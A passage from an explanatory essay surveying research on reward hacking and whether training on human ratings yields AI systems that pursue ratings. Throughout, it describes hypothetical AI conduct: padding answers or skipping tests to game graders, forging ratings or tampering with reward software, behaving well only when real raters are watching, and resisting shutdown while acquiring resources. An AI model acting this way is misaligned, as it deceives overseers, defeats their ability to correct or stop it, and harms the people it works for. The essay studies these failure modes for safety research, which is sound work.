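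More recent work tries to stop optimising when the true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with an auction in which every bidder estimates an item's value and the winner tends to be someone who has overestimated it. Economists call this the winner's curse. The paper proves that for best-of-n and some related methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. If there is a peak, this makes it much easier to locate. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", slightly overstates the result, since the true reward could also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

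In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where it was reversed. They tested a more cautious selection rule that picks high-scoring answers more often but not always, with a parameter controlling how strongly it favours them. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, this rule improved the true reward by about 10% over plain best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates. Tuning the parameter required some examples with known true rewards, so the method makes better use of a small amount of reliable information but still needs it.

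### Two kinds of error

The previous section split a rating into the true value v, the raters' systematic error b, and noise that averages out. A reward model adds an error of its own, e, which is the difference between its prediction and the ratings people would give on average. Its score is:

v + b + e

A search for high scores can exploit either b or e.

More labels and larger reward models reduce e but not b, which is also much harder to detect in an experiment. Suppose a policy learns to write about the quarrelling couples that graders rate 7 instead of 3. If the developers evaluate the policy with similar graders, those graders will also give it a 7, and the experiment will look like a success. The evaluation can reveal only where the reward model differs from the graders, as with the grinning crowd that the model scores 10 and people find horrible.

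The falling curve in Stiennon's experiment is therefore evidence of e. So is the one in Gao's experiment, where b is zero because the gold model's scores count as the truth by definition. Gao and colleagues say that their setting leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people intend.

To measure b, experimenters need a better standard than the ratings they trained on. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor. The researchers noticed the problem because they judged the summaries by a different standard. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their own labellers closely and found that the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This check is useful, but it can't reveal mistakes that labellers and researchers share.

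Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided the difficulty by choosing a task where a program can compute the right answer exactly. The task used rules that allow or block actions by software agents, and a model had to explain each decision by citing the features of the request that mattered, such as the tool involved or the user's role. The true score rewarded citing those features and penalised adding irrelevant ones. Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model with various flawed automatic graders and used the exact score only to monitor training. Since these graders supplied the reward directly, with no learned predictor in between, the damage came from b.

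The model started with a true score of 0.731. Training on the exact score for 150 steps raised it to 0.871, averaged over two runs. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, with no penalty for extra ones. Trained on this grader, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

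Another grader checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision, not its reasons. Before training, its average error was 0.629, compared with 0.239 for the grader that ignored padding. But it did less damage, leaving the model with a true score of 0.714. Almost every explanation already gave the right decision and earned full marks, so in 137 of the 150 steps there was no difference in reward for the model to learn from. A grader that was itself a language model did no harm because it mostly ranked the explanations correctly.

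Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment under ten other conditions. The flawed grader left the model with a lower true score than exact training did in all ten, and the difference was more than two standard errors in seven. The size of the difference varied a lot, and they could not explain why.

Ratings can also cause trouble when raters correctly judge what is in front of them, because people often like something for what it will lead to. A grader might mark a family packing for a holiday as "happy" partly because of the holiday, and a system that searched hard for scenes like this could end up producing families who keep packing and never go on holiday.

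*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical example with three states. An agent waits in the first state, which is worth 0 per step. It can then pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, worth −1, to reach a goal worth M, before returning to the first state to wait again. Suppose M is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Each round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

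Suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1, because people approve of getting closer to the goal. Under this reward, a full round earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there and never reach the goal. Its true average reward is −1, the worst possible in this environment.

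Marklund and colleagues proved that a common method of fitting rewards to human choices can produce this mistake. The method assumes that people compare only what happens in the clips they see, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. The proof that a slight mistake is enough to cause the worst outcome covers only the three-state example, but the researchers expect similar problems wherever a valuable goal is hard to revisit and a step on the way to it is easy to prolong.

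### Whether a KL penalty protects

Developers usually guard against over-optimisation with a KL penalty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard reason, which is that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

The writer Zack Davis and Wentworth debated how much protection this penalty gives, partly through a fictional optimist and pessimist. Davis, who wrote the optimist's part, argued that language models get most of their abilities from learning to predict internet text and that reinforcement learning changes them only a little. He said that threatening or bribing raters would take a model far from where it started, so the penalty should discourage it. Wentworth replied that no one had derived any such safety conclusion from the mathematics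 of KL divergence. He also thought that training on internet text teaches a model how people misjudge things, making their mistakes easier to exploit.

Davis offered Stiennon's curve as evidence. People preferred the policies that had moved a little way from the starting model, and results got worse only for policies that had moved further. Davis was also encouraged that researchers can run such experiments now, while the systems are still too weak to be dangerous. Wentworth objected that Stiennon and colleagues had used human ratings to evaluate the summaries, so their experiment could not show where the ratings themselves were wrong. He was more worried about failures that raters don't notice, such as repeating a popular misconception, inventing citations that no one will check, or giving advice whose harms appear only years later. He thought testing and fixing today's systems works poorly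 on such failures.

A short calculation suggests that each of them is right about a different kind of behaviour. If the starting model does something with probability p, a policy that always does it has a KL divergence from the starting model of at least ln(1/p) nats. That is about 21 nats for always threatening the rater, if the starting model does so once in a billion answers, but only 2.3 for always flattering the user, if it does so in one answer out of ten. The KL penalty therefore discourages bizarre behaviour much more strongly than common human failings, which appear often in the text that language models learn from.

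If a rare exploit scores high enough, a policy can incur a smaller penalty by producing it more often than by improving its ordinary output. In the example at the start of this section, a policy could raise its average score by about 1 in two ways. It could make all the ordinary scenes better by 1 point, which requires a KL divergence of 0.50 nats from the original policy. Or it could leave them alone and produce exploits 10% of the time instead of 0.1%, which requires only 0.37 nats.

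*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that heavy tails make this much worse. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy almost always behaves like the starting model, but very occasionally produces something with an extremely high score. When the heavy tail comes from errors and true value has light tails, the policy's average true value is about the same as the starting model's. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of a true value that has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets true value grow without limit.

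Kwa and colleagues also tested two publicly available reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then used an optimisation method to search for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise its average score by only a few hundredths of a point. They did not find signs of catastrophic Goodhart in these models, although no one can search all the possible strings. Gao's experiments had still shown true reward falling, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

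Gao and colleagues had already found little benefit from the penalty in their experiments. Policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score when they had moved the same distance from the starting policy. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their set-up.

Developers can also collect fresh ratings as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. If they split the same total distance d into k rounds, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of βd log k, assuming the coefficients stay the same across rounds. The new ratings help because they cover the unfamiliar outputs the policy has begun to produce. They correct e but not b, and they come too late if an agent's first use of an exploit does something irreversible.

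Another option is to limit a different measure of distance from the starting model, the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily. Thomas and Kwa report a proof by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues that this limit does bound the gap between proxy and true reward, as long as the two are sufficiently correlated under the starting model. In the exploit example, making every ordinary scene better by 1 point gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.7, while producing exploits 10% of the time gives 9.8, so improving ordinary scenes now requires the smaller divergence. But the limit also prevents good rare outputs from becoming vastly more common, so the method is likely to be useful mainly when the starting model is already capable.

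## What it means for a system to pursue a rating

Claim 2 is about systems that optimise hard for human ratings. To apply it, we need to know what it would take for a system itself to pursue a rating, rather than just be part of a search for high scores.

### Having a concept and aiming at it

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth distinguishes between having a concept and having it as a target. He asks whether some of the AI's thinking uses a concept like the human concept of happiness, and whether the AI has a planning process that targets this concept and drives its behaviour.

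Wentworth explains the difference with an idea from programming. A program can store data in one place and use a *pointer*, which records the location, wherever it needs that data. An AI might use its concept of happiness in a similar way. It could link the concept to the word "happy", use it to predict how a bereaved person will feel, or pass it to a planner as the thing to bring about. Happiness is a target only in the last case. A con artist may understand very well what makes lonely people happy while planning only to get their money. Wentworth uses this picture to clarify what "aiming at a concept" would mean, and doesn't insist that real AI systems are this tidy inside.

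Tyre took this for the familiar distinction between outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* means that the training objective rewards what the developers want. It fails in the running example when the grader marks a staged smile "happy". *Inner alignment* means that the trained system adopts that objective as its own. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives an example of how it can fail. Developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, but coins are the only gold things in its training environment, so it learns to pursue gold things in general. If it later finds gold cupcakes easier to get, it will collect those instead.

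Wentworth replied that he was drawing a different distinction. Outer and inner alignment compare the feedback, which is outside the AI, with something inside it, whereas his two questions are both about the inside. An AI could have excellent concepts of both happiness and how the grader marks photographs, and its planning could aim at either. If it aimed at the grader's marks, it would have adopted exactly what training rewarded, so there would be no inner failure as defined above. Testing how well the AI understands happiness wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would do well whichever concept it aimed at.

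### Where the optimisation happens

Developers could use the same labelled scenes in four ways, which differ in what searches for high ratings.

| Arrangement | What searches for high ratings | What it searches through | If the grader's taste changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor sorts photographs | Nothing | – | No effect until someone refits the predictor |
| A program picks the candidate with the top predicted score | The code that compares the scores | A set of candidates | No effect until someone refits the predictor |
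| A reward model trains a policy | The training process | Possible settings of the policy's parameters | No effect until someone retrains the policy |
| An agent plans towards its own idea of the rating | The agent, while it acts | Plans for acting in the world | The agent can change its plans as soon as it finds out |

Suppose a photo library uses the predictor to sort pictures into "happy" and "unhappy" folders. Training searched for parameters that made accurate predictions, and no part of the system searches for high scores.

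If the library instead generates a hundred scenes and displays the one with the highest score, it is using best-of-n sampling. A few lines of code do the search, which is limited to those hundred scenes, but the chosen scene can still be as bad as the grinning crowds.

With reinforcement learning, the search happens earlier, during training. Alex Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them, such as a habit of grabbing any rubbish in view, and the robot need not have any representation of the button. Once training is over, the developers can delete the reward model and the policy will behave as before. The policy may have learned bad habits. The model that Arunkumar and colleagues trained with a flawed grader learned to pad its explanations, but it could have done so without any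 representation of the grader.

An agent that plans towards ratings searches for plans while it acts. It predicts each plan's consequences, estimates the rating they would receive, and carries out the plan with the highest estimate. It can therefore find ways to get a high rating that never came up in training, including interfering with the grader. Only this kind of agent optimises for ratings in the sense that claim 2 requires.

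We have to look at the whole system to classify it. If the hundred candidates were plans for acting in the world, and the predictor estimated the rating each plan would lead to, the generator, predictor and comparison would together form an agent that plans towards ratings, although not a very capable one. A policy trained with a reward model might also develop this kind of planning inside its own network, and Claim 3 is that it will.

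### Habits, loopholes and reward-seeking

Nobody can identify a large neural network's target just by inspecting the network, so researchers have tried to define pursuit by what a system would do in different circumstances.

Turner complains that the common term "reward hacking" covers two different things. One is *reward optimisation*, trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that calculates it. The other is *specification gaming*, finding an unintended solution that earns a high reward. For example, a model asked to write a working program might write one that just contains the expected answers to the tests.

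Turner's test for a reward optimiser is a choice between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. In the running example, the AI could either get a rating of "happy" recorded without producing any scene, or produce a scene of real happiness that no one will rate. A reward optimiser reliably chooses the recorded rating.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* more broadly, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. Reward-seeking in this sense depends on whether the model would behave differently if someone changed only its beliefs about the grader.

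This definition doesn't depend on why the model wants the grader's approval. Carlsmith compares such models to engineers who want good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. One engineer may like good reviews for their own sake, while another wants them to get a raise and buy a nicer house. Højmark and colleagues would count both as reward-seeking. Turner's description of reward optimisation covers only the first, since the second values the review only as a means to the raise. But both could meet his test, because the second engineer would also choose a good review without a widget over a good widget without a review.

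Another difference between the definitions appears in the case of a student who knows that her examiner likes long introductions. Knowing this doesn't make her reward-seeking if she would write the same essay for any examiner, but she is reward-seeking to some degree if she writes a long introduction for this examiner and would write a short one for another. Even then, her concern for marks may affect little besides her introductions, so she might still pass Turner's test by preferring a good essay with no mark to a top mark for a blank page.

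She might also have concluded that long introductions make essays better, since an experienced examiner likes them. Her writing would then depend on her beliefs about the examiner even though she only wanted to write a good essay. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call *belief transfer*, with language models, which took one party's preference as evidence of what another party wanted. Their solution is to have the grader prefer one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. The student, for example, would find out that the readers she is writing for hate long introductions.

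A coding model that has learned to mark difficult tests so that the testing software skips them is engaging in specification gaming. If the model would keep skipping tests after learning that its grader penalises this, the habit is not reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also exclude from reward-seeking a well-known boat-racing program that learned to go round in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race, because it had no notion of a grader. They admit that the boundary is blurred, since models can be more or less aware of their situation.

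Turner's test is harder to apply to the coding model. The model gets the reward without doing the task when it skips a test, so a single choice of this kind can't distinguish a habit from a goal. The word "reliably" in Turner's definition helps, because a habit of skipping tests won't earn the model any reward for writing a poem, whereas a reward optimiser would look for another way to get it. Turner allows that an agent could be a reward optimiser without representing reward at all, so a large enough collection of habits might meet his definition, but it could not meet the one that Højmark and colleagues use.

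A model's stated reasons also don't establish whether it is pursuing a rating. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. It could also want the reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

Neither definition includes hard optimisation, which claim 2 needs. A model that switches from single to double quotation marks because it thinks the grader prefers them is reward-seeking, but harmless. A model may also be reward-seeking only in some settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model could think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. The system in claim 2 must keep pursuing ratings in unfamiliar situations and be able to find new ways of getting them.

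Wentworth thinks that capable systems will tend to be good at inventing new ways to please graders. In his view, an AI is general roughly to the extent that it plans using a model of the world and its own concepts, because fixed habits don't carry over to new problems. Tyre was not sure, because GPT-4 was already fairly general and Tyre guessed that it was closer to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. If capable systems work that way, they could have many habits that please graders without being able to invent new ones.

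### Which rating the system would pursue

As Carlsmith describes it, the rating process collects information about what the model did, a person or program evaluates that information, and a computer stores the result and uses it to update the model. The results of these steps normally agree during training. If a scene looks happy in the photograph, the grader labels it "happy" and the database records "happy". A system that pursues ratings could be aiming at any of these steps, and it would make no difference which until the system could make one happen without the others.

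Wentworth imagines a powerful AI that has finished training and is now at work in the world. He describes three things that "the rating" could mean to it, each with a different result:

- **A hypothetical viewer's verdict.** The AI's concept might amount to whether a person who looked at a few snapshots, taken at certain places and times, would give them a thumbs up. The AI would then arrange whatever a camera would see at those places and times, and use the rest of the universe in any way that helped. There might be a perfect picnic in front of each camera and no people anywhere else.
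- **The actual raters' button presses.** The AI would lock the raters into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button for ever.
- **The stored record.** The AI would take over the rating software and fill the database with thumbs up. Wentworth considers this the luckiest of the three, but adds that the AI might go on to fill the universe with such databases.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also warns that an agent that maximises reward may have an incentive to alter the code or output of a program that calculates the reward. If the program learned from human feedback, the agent may also have an incentive to influence that feedback. The paper compares some of this to people taking drugs that produce pleasure directly. It argues that people can easily see how such tricks would increase reward, so there is no reason in principle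 why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not see it too.

An agent can't work out from experience alone which interpretation of its reward its designers intended. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal only through what it observes. Suppose we send it a large reward whenever we are satisfied with the state of the world, and leave it to discover what satisfied us. It may conclude that we wanted the reward itself to be sent. No observation can prove this wrong, because every past reward fits the theory, and if the agent tests it by sending itself a reward, the reward arrives as predicted.

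Tyre objected that training would penalise behaviour like this. Developers could put the AI in a simulation where it had the chance to lock simulated raters into suits, and rate it very badly if it did. Wentworth agreed that the AI would then learn to behave well in the simulation, but thought it could do so for the wrong reason. An AI that understands its training knows that the real raters, outside the simulation, will rate it badly for locking up simulated people, so it leaves them alone. When it later has the chance to lock up the real raters, the same reasoning leads it to do so, because the real ratings will then be excellent. The AI only needs an accurate idea of where its ratings come from to act this way, and doesn't have to deceive anyone or plan beyond the current task.

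Forging ratings might do other people little harm if the AI filled its database with thumbs up and then stopped. The usual reason to expect it to continue is that a hard optimiser can always make its success a little more secure. Suppose the AI values every year that the database stays full, and there is a 1% chance each year that people will switch it off. It can expect about 100 good years. Reducing the chance to 0.1% raises that to about 1,000, so the AI has a strong reason to stop people interfering and to keep acquiring energy and equipment to protect itself. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports a similar conclusion by Cohen and colleagues, that under certain assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for things like growing food.

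How far this argument applies depends on which reward the agent wants. Carlsmith distinguishes between caring about reward for the present *episode*, roughly the stretch of time that training pushes the model to optimise over, and caring about reward for all time. The calculation about switching off assumes the agent cares about reward for all time. An agent that cared only about its rating for the next hour would gain nothing from centuries of security, though it might still seize the rating software if it could do so within the hour.

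It also matters whether the agent can affect the verdict. Carlsmith contrasts a real rating process with a hypothetical one, such as what the graders of 2023 would have thought of something done in 2024. An agent has a clear reason to interfere with a real process. It has less reason to interfere with the hypothetical one, because an agent in 2024 can't bribe or physically control the graders of 2023. Carlsmith is unsure what an agent that cared about a hypothetical verdict would do, but still worries that it would seek power. If the hypothetical graders see only snapshots, as in Wentworth's example, the agent can deceive them by staging the scenes.

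Claim 2 is therefore most convincing for a very capable agent that cares about real ratings far into the future. The case is weaker for an agent with a short horizon or few ways to act, even if it cares only about ratings.

### Rewards received and outcomes judged

Daniel Dewey drew a related contrast in 2011, between agents that maximise a reward signal and agents that judge outcomes by a utility function, which assigns each possible future a value. Let *h* be a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, and P(h | a) the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a*. An agent that maximises reward chooses the action with the highest value of

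Σ P(h | a) × R(h)

where the sum covers all possible histories and R(h) is the total reward the agent receives in each. An agent with a utility function U chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

The formulas look almost the same, but R(h) is a number the agent will receive in the future, by whatever route then exists, whereas U is a standard the agent has now and uses to evaluate its predictions. Suppose one plan leads to a picnic with a true value of 8, which the grader will record as 7. Another plan forges a rating of 10 but makes nobody happier, so its true value is 0. An agent that maximises reward will choose the forgery, while one whose U measures happiness will choose the picnic. The second agent can predict that the forgery would put a 10 in the database, but that number doesn't count towards U.

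If U depends only on what the agent observes, the agent could increase U by hanging pictures of picnics in front of its own cameras. Hibbard (2014) argues that agents can avoid this self-delusion if their utility functions apply to their model of the environment instead. A picture would no longer increase U, because the agent's model would include the picture but no picnic.

No one knows how to write down a utility function for human happiness, so Dewey proposed *value learners*, which are uncertain about the right one and learn about it from experience. *Value learners & wireheading* explains how they choose. For each possible history, the agent works out how probable each utility function would be in the light of that history, and averages their values accordingly:

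Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

The second sum covers all the utility functions the agent considers possible. A rating is now evidence about what people value and has no value in itself. If the agent forges a "happy" label, its history includes the forgery, and a sensible rule for P(U | h) will give the label no weight. But the formula doesn't guarantee a sensible rule. If the rule counted forged labels as evidence, the agent could gain by forging labels indicating that people wanted whatever was easiest to provide.

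*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes a later proposal, "current-RF optimization", that protects the reward function (RF) in a similar way. The agent uses its current reward function to score every future it predicts, including futures in which someone has rewritten that function, so rewriting it can't improve a plan's score.

These designs deal with tampering, but they don't ensure the function is right. Suppose developers fit a rating predictor to the happy and unhappy scenes and install it as U. The agent will have no reason to forge records or lock up raters, but it will still value the quarrelling couple at 7, and if it searches hard enough it will find the grinning crowds. In effect, it pursues the verdict a fixed, hypothetical grader would give, plus the predictor's own errors.

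Dewey wrote that reinforcement learning, when used in the real world, can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. That is true of an agent programmed to use the first formula. But training a neural network with rewards doesn't program any of these formulas into it, and Turner denies that such a network will pursue reward simply because it was trained with rewards.

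## The argument that training on ratings produces systems that pursue ratings

Training a network with rewards doesn't write a goal into it, so anyone who holds claim 3 has to explain why the network would come to pursue ratings. Wentworth's reason for expecting this is that an AI would have earned more by pursuing ratings wherever ratings and happiness differed in training. His reasoning relies on at least five premises:

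- (a) The model has a concept of the rating process.
- (b) Ratings and the intended concept diverge in some training cases.
- (c) Acting on the concept of the rating process scores higher in those cases.
- (d) Training strengthens whatever led to higher scores.
- (e) A general system acts by planning towards its concepts more than by fixed habits.

If all five are true, training should gradually strengthen plans that aim at ratings, at the expense of plans that aim at happiness.

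### Whether the model knows about ratings

When Turner wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022, he was mostly thinking of agents that learn from scratch, like the robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. Premise (a) looked doubtful for these agents. Turner argued that reward could become their main goal only if they began pursuing it early, before other goals had formed. But an agent that has just started learning doesn't know what reward is, and by the time the robot found out about the button, it would already care about rubbish. People seem to develop similarly, coming to value their friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

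Turner has since dropped this argument because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore think about reward from the first task, and training can strengthen those thoughts. In 2022 he had noted that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, partly because models have also read a lot about clever AIs that chase reward and may imitate them. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimiser unless developers instruct it or deliberately train it to be one.

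Wentworth told Davis that pretraining makes raters' errors easier to exploit, because it also teaches the model about the raters. A model that has read the internet can easily learn that a person who is offered $100 to classify a picture as an apple will probably do so. Davis thought that being able to explain bribery when asked is different from trying to maximise one's own reward. That is true, but premise (a) requires only that the model has the concept, and whether the model acts on it depends on the other premises.

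A model's idea of what the grader rewards can also be wrong. OpenAI describes models that reason about how they are being tested and scored, which it calls metagaming. In a test where the right response is to refuse dangerous instructions, a model may realise that it is in an alignment test but conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction. The model satisfies (a), but acting on its mistaken concept would lower its score. By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, metagaming was sometimes so elaborate that OpenAI found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

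### When pursuing ratings pays

Premise (b) follows from the raters' systematic errors, as long as some of those errors come up in training. Tyre at first hoped to keep the most dangerous errors out of training. If people scored a fixed set of descriptions that the AI in training hadn't written, the AI would have no chance to learn what fools people. Tyre then realised that the developers would use the scores to fit a reward model, and the AI would learn to exploit that model instead.

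For (c), imagine 100 requests for happy scenes. In 90 of them, the happiest scene the AI can produce is also the one the grader likes best. In the other 10, the happiest scene looks dull in a photograph, and the grader would mark it "unhappy" but mark a staged smile "happy". An AI that always aims at happiness gets 90 good ratings, and one that always aims at ratings gets 100.

The second AI gets its extra ratings only if its tricks work. Davis asked why GPT-4 didn't threaten or bribe raters if it was clever enough to think of it. Wentworth answered that raters know the model can't hurt or pay them. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which each person had to get a partner to open a clenched fist just by talking. Threats and empty promises failed. He remembered only two people succeeding. One handed over a dollar, and the other, Wentworth himself, tricked his partner into thinking the exercise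 had ended. He therefore expects models to exploit raters in less obvious and more effective ways than threats. This makes (c) more plausible for capable models than for weak ones, but it also makes the absence of threats little evidence either way.

The AI also has to try a trick before training can reinforce it. Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behaviour with the highest possible reward, but only if it explores far more widely than a real agent can. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Turner pointed out that if these results applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. Davis made the same point about heroin. Taking it would make him more likely to take it again, and he avoids it because he doesn't want to become an addict.

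A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the AI aims at ratings on a fraction *p* of requests and at happiness on the rest, and the two aims get different ratings on a fraction *d* of requests. Under a standard training method called policy gradient, the log-odds that the AI will aim at ratings increase at a rate proportional to:

d × p × (1 − p)

If *p* is zero, nothing changes. If *p* starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, the AI needs about 90 times as much training before it aims at ratings half the time. Halving *d*, for example by correcting half of the raters' errors, only doubles the training needed. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a similarly simplified model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" effects and to study how much depends on a model's state when reinforcement learning begins.

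This objection is weaker for a model that has already learned about raters. A robot that learns from scratch can find a trick for getting high ratings only by accident, but a language model that sometimes reasons about what the grader will like can work one out and try it deliberately. Whether training produces a system that pursues ratings therefore depends on how often the pretrained model reasons this way at the start, which we can't determine from the formula.

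### What reward strengthens

Premise (d) is close to Turner's account of reinforcement learning, but he draws a different conclusion from it. In his example, you go out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include the thought that it would be fun to see your friends, and the habit of raising a slice to your mouth when you're hungry. None of these is about reward. If you had instead gone because you expected pizza to activate your reward circuitry, the first bite would have strengthened that thought and made you slightly more like someone who pursues reward for its own sake.

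For Turner, the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimiser is to already make some decisions with reward in mind. In 2022 he saw no particular reason to expect this. He asked why an agent that puts rubbish away in a blue room would start out thinking about reward rather than about blue walls. For language models there is now a reason, because their training data includes a great deal about AIs that want reward and presumably very little about AIs that want blue walls.

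The usual response to Turner is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. He thinks the same reasoning would wrongly predict that evolution produced people who aim at reproductive success. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours pursuing the goal, or red objects, just as much as pursuing reward.

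Wentworth's argument avoids part of this objection because it concerns cases where good ratings and happiness don't coincide, and in those cases training does favour ratings. But other motives fit the ratings just as well. An AI might aim at happiness in general and have a separate fondness for smiles in front of cameras. That AI would also get 100 good ratings out of 100, without thinking about a grader. Premises (a) to (d) are therefore evidence against training producing an AI that pursues only happiness, but they don't show that pursuing ratings is the most likely alternative.

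Turner also argued that an agent would have a reason to protect the goals it already has. If the robot cares about clearing rubbish and understands its training, it can predict that pressing its own reward button would make it care more about the button and less about rubbish, so it leaves the button alone. This argument holds only if the earlier goal has formed and is strong enough, which is less certain for a model that knew about reward from the beginning.

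The evidence from people is only partly reassuring. Turner acknowledges that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over pizza that gave them no pleasure, even if they got no pizza. He expected generally intelligent agents to value reward too, but as a secondary motive. He also argues that if nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about human values, nobody knows how to make it reliably care about reward either.

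### Habits, plans and the simulated raters

Premise (e) matters because the AI's motives may be mixed in this way. If one planning process aimed at one concept drives everything the AI does, a change of target learned from a few staged smiles will affect all of its behaviour. If the AI instead has many separate habits, it might learn to stage smiles and change very little else.

Wentworth's reason for believing (e) is that fixed habits don't carry over to new problems. Tyre doubted it because GPT-4 seemed fairly general without much planning of this kind. Both qualified their positions. Wentworth thinks humans are a jumble of instincts and planning because we are barely general enough to have taken over the world. Developers may train an AI well past that point, and instincts would then matter less. But an AI that becomes powerful mainly after training, for instance because people find better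 ways of prompting it, may also be barely general enough, and could keep many of its habits. Tyre tentatively accepted that any system worth calling a general intelligence would do some planning towards concepts. Habits might survive where planning takes too many resources, though. For example, people could constantly calculate whether loyalty to their friends benefits them, but this takes effort and others may notice, so actually caring about friends works about as well. An AI with more computing power might rely less on such shortcuts.

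A commenter on the exchange thought that Turner and his associates were imagining "much weaker optimization processes" than Yudkowsky was. The commenter found Turner's arguments sensible for systems like ChatGPT, which learn by imitating text and then from human feedback on individual actions. The commenter found them much less convincing for AI that works more like a brain, or for a model inside a larger system that keeps finding and using new information. Developers have since moved towards agents that work on long tasks, so the second kind of system is more relevant than it was in 2023.

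Tyre's example of social status supports (e) but not the rest of the argument. People evolved a concept of status and a strong drive to pursue it, and they pursue it successfully in careers that did not exist when the drive evolved. This shows that people can plan towards a concept in unfamiliar circumstances. But the concept they pursue is status, which used to go along with having more descendants, rather than reproductive success itself. Turner predicts this sort of outcome for AI.

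The disagreement is clearest in Wentworth's case of the AI that spares simulated raters only because the real ones would disapprove. He says each good rating it gets for this strengthens the same reasoning that would later lead it to lock up the real raters. The AI has an ordinary reason to suspect it is in a simulation, because by assumption it has an accurate model of its training, which includes simulations.

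Tyre doubted that training would produce only this reasoning. Early in training, the AI won't have a detailed model of the rating process, and "don't hurt the humans" is a much easier idea to form. Training would strengthen that idea first, and some of it might survive once the AI works out where its ratings come from.

Tyre noticed that this hope requires the AI to generalise by the right amount. Bad ratings for stabbing, shooting and freezing people should teach it not to violate anyone's bodily autonomy. If it generalises too little, it might object to stabbing people with pine-handled knives but not with birch-handled ones. If it generalises too much, it will conclude that all of these examples were about getting good ratings, and will no longer object to hurting people when that would improve the ratings. Wentworth expects a very intelligent system to generalise too much, because intelligence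 is largely the ability to find the true explanation of what one observes, and the true explanation of the ratings is the rating process.

The simulated case can't by itself show whether training on ratings produces an AI that pursues ratings. The raters are right that locking people up is bad, so an AI that cares about people and one that cares about ratings would behave identically and get the same reward. Any pressure to pursue ratings has to come from cases where the raters are wrong, such as when staged smiles fool them. Learning to exploit those errors would make the AI dangerous to the raters only if it also weakened the AI's objection to hurting people. That is likely if everything the AI does serves a single goal, and much less likely if its motives are largely separate.

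Tyre also considered an AI that learned early to care about people and later understood its training. It might give raters exactly what they wanted, errors included, so that training would not change its values. Once free of training, it would act on those values, which Tyre imagined as some combination of getting high ratings and not hurting anyone. Tyre called this scenario bizarre, but it follows from the same assumptions about planning and self-awareness that Wentworth uses.

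### Several motives can earn the same reward

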